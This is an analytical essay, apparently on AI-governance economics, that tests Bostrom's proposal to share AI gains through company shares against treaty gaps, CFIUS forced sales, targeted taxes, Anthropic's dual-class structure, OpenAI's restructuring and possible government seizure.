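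Foreign investors have used a holding company to guard against seizure by the United States before, and it did little to protect them. General Aniline & Film, an American maker of dyes and photographic film, had links to the German chemical group IG Farben through a Swiss company, Interhandel. In 1942 the United States seized most of General Aniline's shares as enemy property. Interhandel said it had cut its ties to the Germans, and Switzerland took the case to the International Court of Justice. In 1959 the court declined to decide it because Interhandel had not finished its lawsuit in America. In 1963, 21 years after the seizure, Interhandel settled for part of the proceeds from a sale of the shares. Model weights stored abroad would be harder to seize than a factory in America, but only if the company kept no copy at home.

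The last and most distinctive safeguard in the table is share ownership by political and economic elites. Bostrom hopes these shareholders will defend the company's property rights, and he compares them to the prominent local families that multinationals bring in as co-investors. This should work against nationalisation, which hurts all owners at once.

Having American co-owners protects foreign shareholders much less well against a measure aimed only at foreigners. Suppose Americans own 70% of a company worth 1,000 and foreigners own 30%. If the government seized the company without compensation, American owners would lose 700, so they would fight. If it made foreigners sell their shares to Americans at half price, American owners would lose nothing and the buyers would gain 150. Ghana and Nigeria forced similar sales to local owners. Americans with property abroad would have some reason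 to object, since foreign governments could retaliate against it, but those with the most to lose from retaliation may not be the ones buying the AI shares.

### Which investors have a treaty

The United States has about 40 bilateral investment treaties in force, mostly with countries that have little capital to invest abroad. Few of the large foreign investors in American AI come from countries with such a treaty.

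| Investor's home | Agreement with the United States | Can the investor start arbitration? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, South Korea | Trade agreements with investment chapters | Yes |
| Japan, Germany, Netherlands | Commercial treaties from the 1950s | No, but the home state could sue at the International Court of Justice |
| Australia | Trade agreement without investor arbitration | No |
| China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Norway, Britain | No modern investment treaty | No |

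GIC, a Singaporean state fund that has invested in Anthropic, could therefore bring a claim. The Japanese company SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and the Qatari and Emirati state funds that have bought into American AI companies could not. A Gulf fund could try to hold its shares through a subsidiary in Singapore, but American treaties usually let the US government deny protection to a shell company with no real business in the treaty country.

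Even a covered investor is subject to the security exception. The 2012 American model treaty lets each state take measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Lawyers call this wording self-judging because the state decides what is necessary. The older American treaty with Argentina lacks the words "it considers", so tribunals decided whether Argentina's emergency measures after its 2001 financial collapse had been necessary, and they reached different conclusions.

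Lawyers often argue that a state must still invoke a self-judging exception in good faith. The American trade agreements with South Korea and Colombia leave little room for that argument, because they require a tribunal to find that the exception applies once a state invokes it. This exception helped Colombia defeat an American investor's claim over a seized property development in Medellín in 2024.

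The US government could easily describe an AI company as a security matter, because it has already done so. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to agree to every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

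The American Constitution may protect a friendly foreign investor better than any treaty does. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, even if it does so for security reasons. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that this rule protected a Russian company, which it called an "alien friend", after the government requisitioned the company's contracts for two ships in the First World War. Enemies have no such protection in wartime, as Interhandel found when the government suspected it of being an enemy. This exception is a problem for Bostrom's plan, which depends on rival states believing that their shares are safe.

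A new treaty could cover AI shares specifically and leave out the security exception. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and Congress could later pass a law that overrides it in American courts. The United States would still owe compensation under international law, but nobody could force it to pay.

### Taking the gains without taking the shares

A government can also remove a foreign investor through screening. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign purchases that could threaten national security, and the president can order a buyer to sell even after a deal has closed. Courts can require a fair procedure but cannot review the president's judgement about security. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had forced a venture fund of Saudi Arabia's state oil company to sell its shares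 in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Altman had backed.

Investors don't always lose money in a forced sale. The Chinese company Kunlun paid about $245 million for the dating app Grindr and sold it for about $600 million after CFIUS objected to Kunlun's ownership. But a partner in an AI deal wants to own its share when the large gains arrive. If the government makes the partner sell two years earlier, even at a fair price, the partner gets what investors expect the share to be worth at that time and has no claim if it turns out to be worth more.

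CFIUS mainly worries about investors who gain control, a board seat or access to technical secrets. President Trump's February 2025 investment policy aimed to keep Chinese investors away from American technology, but it welcomed passive investments from all foreigners as long as the shares gave them no influence. A rival state is therefore most likely to be able to keep shares that give it no say over how the company uses AI.

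Taxes are harder to guard against. Suppose a partner owns 10% of a company that earns 100 a year. After the ordinary 21% American corporate tax, the partner's share of the profit is 7.9. If Congress adds a special 50% tax on AI profits, that share falls to 2.9, although the partner still owns 10% of the company. Unlike foreigners, American citizens can recover some of the tax through public spending. In 1980 Congress imposed a similar tax on oil, taking up to 70% of the difference between the market price and a base price, and kept it for eight years.

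Congress can also tax foreigners separately from Americans. Foreign governments generally pay no American tax on dividends from small shareholdings, but Congress could repeal that exemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes by up to 20 percentage points on investors from countries whose taxes the bill treated as unfair. The threat of this increase led the other G7 countries to agree to exempt American companies from parts of a global minimum tax, and Congress then dropped the plan.

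The American model treaty gives investors little protection against taxes. An investor can claim that a tax amounts to expropriation, but it must first ask the tax authorities of both countries whether it does. If they agree within 180 days that it does not, the claim ends. Bostrom has told readers that his model allows higher taxes on enormous incomes and rules out only rates approaching 100%. Taxes that his model allows could therefore still take much of a partner's share.

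The US government could also become an owner. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which it holds stakes and describes the stakes as bids for control rather than rescues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that President Trump spoke favourably in June of making the public partners in AI companies. Altman has suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. If a company did this by issuing new shares, a partner with 10% would end up with 9.5%. This loss is modest, but nothing would prevent the government from asking for more shares later.

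### What an Anthropic share conveys

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave the public its first chance to buy the company's shares directly. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the sale, almost completely separates the right to profits from the right to make decisions.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
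| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters only | No |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that holders of Class A shares generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. The exception is when most of the founders can't agree, because their share is then voted in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose control if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days, which would leave the trust in charge of the board. Until then, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust,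 according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Shareholders' claim on profits is limited because the company pays them only when its board decides to, and Mowshowitz tells buyers to expect no dividends. Until the company pays dividends, shareholders make money by selling to someone who expects it to be worth more later. The board must also balance shareholders' interests against those of the people affected by the company's conduct and against the company's mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The board could lawfully give up profit for that mission, which may be good for the world but makes a share a weaker promise of money.

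A buyer also pays the market price, which already includes what investors expect AI to earn, so it gains only if the company does better than the market expects. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was aiming for before the listing, 1% of the company would have cost $14 billion. Under a sharing promise, the leader instead gives a share in return for chips, data or restraint. A partner that wants more than it could buy for itself should ask for shares as payment.

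Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, and that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The founders have about 240 million shares each and together own nearly 10% of the company, so their pledges cover roughly another 8%. No particular country or partner has a claim to any of these shares.

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that this structure may make the company cheap to seize. If a company has 100 million ordinary shares worth $2 each, the government must pay about $200 million to take all of them, or $102 million for a controlling 51%. At Anthropic, it could take only the Class F and Class T shares, which control the company but have no claim on its profits. The just compensation for two such shares might be far below the value of the company. The other shareholders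 would keep their property, and Porcaro thinks they might have a surprisingly weak case for compensation, because the filing warns them that the trust may act against their economic interests.

No court has ruled on such a seizure, and Porcaro expects lawsuits and resignations by engineers. If a government pushed the founders out, their share might also lapse after 90 days, although the government would still have the trust's share and with it a majority of the board. If the plan worked, foreign shareholders would own the same percentage of the company as before, but its new managers would have little interest in paying them.

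The government can also lower the shares' value without changing who owns the company. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists lost revenue among the possible effects of government action. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) quotes Anthropic's concern about "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to its views on safety.

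### How OpenAI rewrote its terms

Companies can change their promises too. When OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, it told them that it might never make a profit and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Its published structure also let the nonprofit's board decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights would cover only technology developed before then, so AGI itself would stay under the nonprofit's control.

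The restructuring of October 2025 changed both arrangements. The table combines OpenAI's own account with the announcement it made jointly with Microsoft.

| Subject | Before | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Ordinary stock with no cap |
| Nonprofit's claim | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the company, plus a warrant |
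| Microsoft's claim | A capped share of profits | About 27% of the company, worth some $135 billion |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | The nonprofit's board | An independent panel must verify OpenAI's declaration |
| Microsoft's rights to AGI models | None | Rights to models and products until 2032, including after AGI |
| Computing power | Microsoft had the right of first refusal to supply it | OpenAI could buy elsewhere, but committed to another $250 billion from Microsoft |

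OpenAI's board, Microsoft and other investors agreed to the changes, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object after winning concessions. The public had no vote, although OpenAI had made the original promise for its benefit.

Whether the nonprofit loses by the exchange depends on OpenAI's eventual value, V, and the total the caps would have let investors take, K. Under the caps the nonprofit would have received V − K, and now it owns 0.26V, leaving aside the warrant and later dilution. The nonprofit does worse under the new terms if V is more than about 1.35 times K. If the caps totalled $1 trillion, it does better as long as OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion. If OpenAI reaches $10 trillion with the same caps, the nonprofit has $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion.

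In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI needed its agreement to change the existing contracts.

Microsoft's own bargain has partly obsolesced. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, then had a right of first refusal, and lost that too as OpenAI found other suppliers. In April 2026 the two companies agreed that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would end in 2030 and have a total limit, whether or not AGI arrived. But Microsoft received a large shareholding and a longer licence in return for much of what it gave up. It had enforceable contracts and OpenAI still needed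 it, whereas the intended beneficiaries of the caps had neither advantage.

### Whether Washington can bind itself

Critics of Bostrom's plan object that no American government can credibly promise foreigners that later governments will leave their shares alone. Bostrom has replied that investors still buy American assets in large amounts, and that the interest rate on long-term government bonds is not high by historical standards. He adds that if people trust American property law more than other American commitments, that is a reason to build a deal on property law.

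The reply is fair, but investors are judging a government that borrows nearly $2 trillion a year and would have to pay much higher interest if it frightened lenders. An American government rich from AI might not need to borrow. The United States has also broken a promise to its bondholders. Many of its bonds promised payment in gold dollars of a fixed value, and Congress cancelled that promise in 1933. The dollar then lost 41% of its value in gold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that Congress had no right to break its promise to the holders of government bonds, but it awarded nothing to the bondholder who sued because he had shown no loss.

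A later case is more encouraging. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules, which Congress abolished in 1989. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts, even though Congress could change the law. A partner would therefore do better with a stabilisation clause that promises compensation than with a pledge or a general statute. Such a clause would protect it against a government that wants to avoid paying but still obeys its courts.

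China would be a harder place for the plan. Because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership, foreigners who invest in many Chinese internet companies own shares in a Cayman Islands company with a contractual right to the Chinese business's profits, not shares in the business itself. In July 2021 China ordered companies that tutored schoolchildren in core subjects to become nonprofits. Tutoring companies listed in New York lost most of their value within months, and their foreign shareholders got no compensation.

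Bostrom has answered that a Chinese version of his model would, by definition, give foreign investors reasonable protection, so weak property rights make that version less likely but not less desirable. That is true, but a partner has to decide based on the protection that exists. If the leader turned out to be Chinese, shares would be a much weaker promise than they are in the United States. Buying shares in leading companies in both countries would at least reduce the damage from choosing the wrong one.

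### People with no shares, and states with no security

Bostrom acknowledges that most people in the world own few or no shares, but he compares his plan with what he considers the realistic alternative, a project owned by the US government. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. If only Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned the project, and they owned it equally, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shares is 0.90 to 0.92. He adds that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and that governments would tax some of the profits.

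The comparison favours Bostrom's plan but reveals little about the poor. The poorest half of the world would own almost nothing in either case, and the Gini coefficient would barely change if they owned nothing at all. Poor countries' governments could buy shares for their citizens only by spending less on something else. Bostrom's plan spreads the gains among people in many countries who already have wealth, which may help keep the peace between those countries, but someone would still have to give shares to everybody else.

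Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint government project in which the United States would own 52% and the other founding members, which include Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models, half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. Countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

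The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. To stop the United States from taking over the project once it had AGI, every founding member's leaders would have access to off-switches in the data centres, and each member would hold part of the encrypted model weights. This gives other countries much more power than an Anthropic share does, so the United States has less reason to agree. Forethought thinks the United States might agree anyway if it feared losing chips and chipmaking machines from the other founders, whose leverage is strongest before AGI arrives.

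A rival state could also object that money doesn't protect it from attack. Bostrom concedes that the United States might keep its best AI from other countries, and that rivals such as China may continue their own programmes even if they own many American shares and trust the United States to respect them. He replies that rivals would have even stronger reasons to continue if Americans owned everything, and that governments could add arms control agreements and non-aggression pacts. He also thinks shares could be the deciding reason for rivals not to race if it became clear that a race was extremely dangerous for everyone.

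These replies support buying shares in addition to a rival's other protections, but not in place of them. The shares would be worth most if the United States gained an enormous lead, which is also when it could most easily confiscate them. A rival that gave up its own programme in return for shares would have nothing left to defend them with. A smaller partner that could never have built its own AI gives up much less by accepting shares, so the exchange suits Singapore or Norway better than China.
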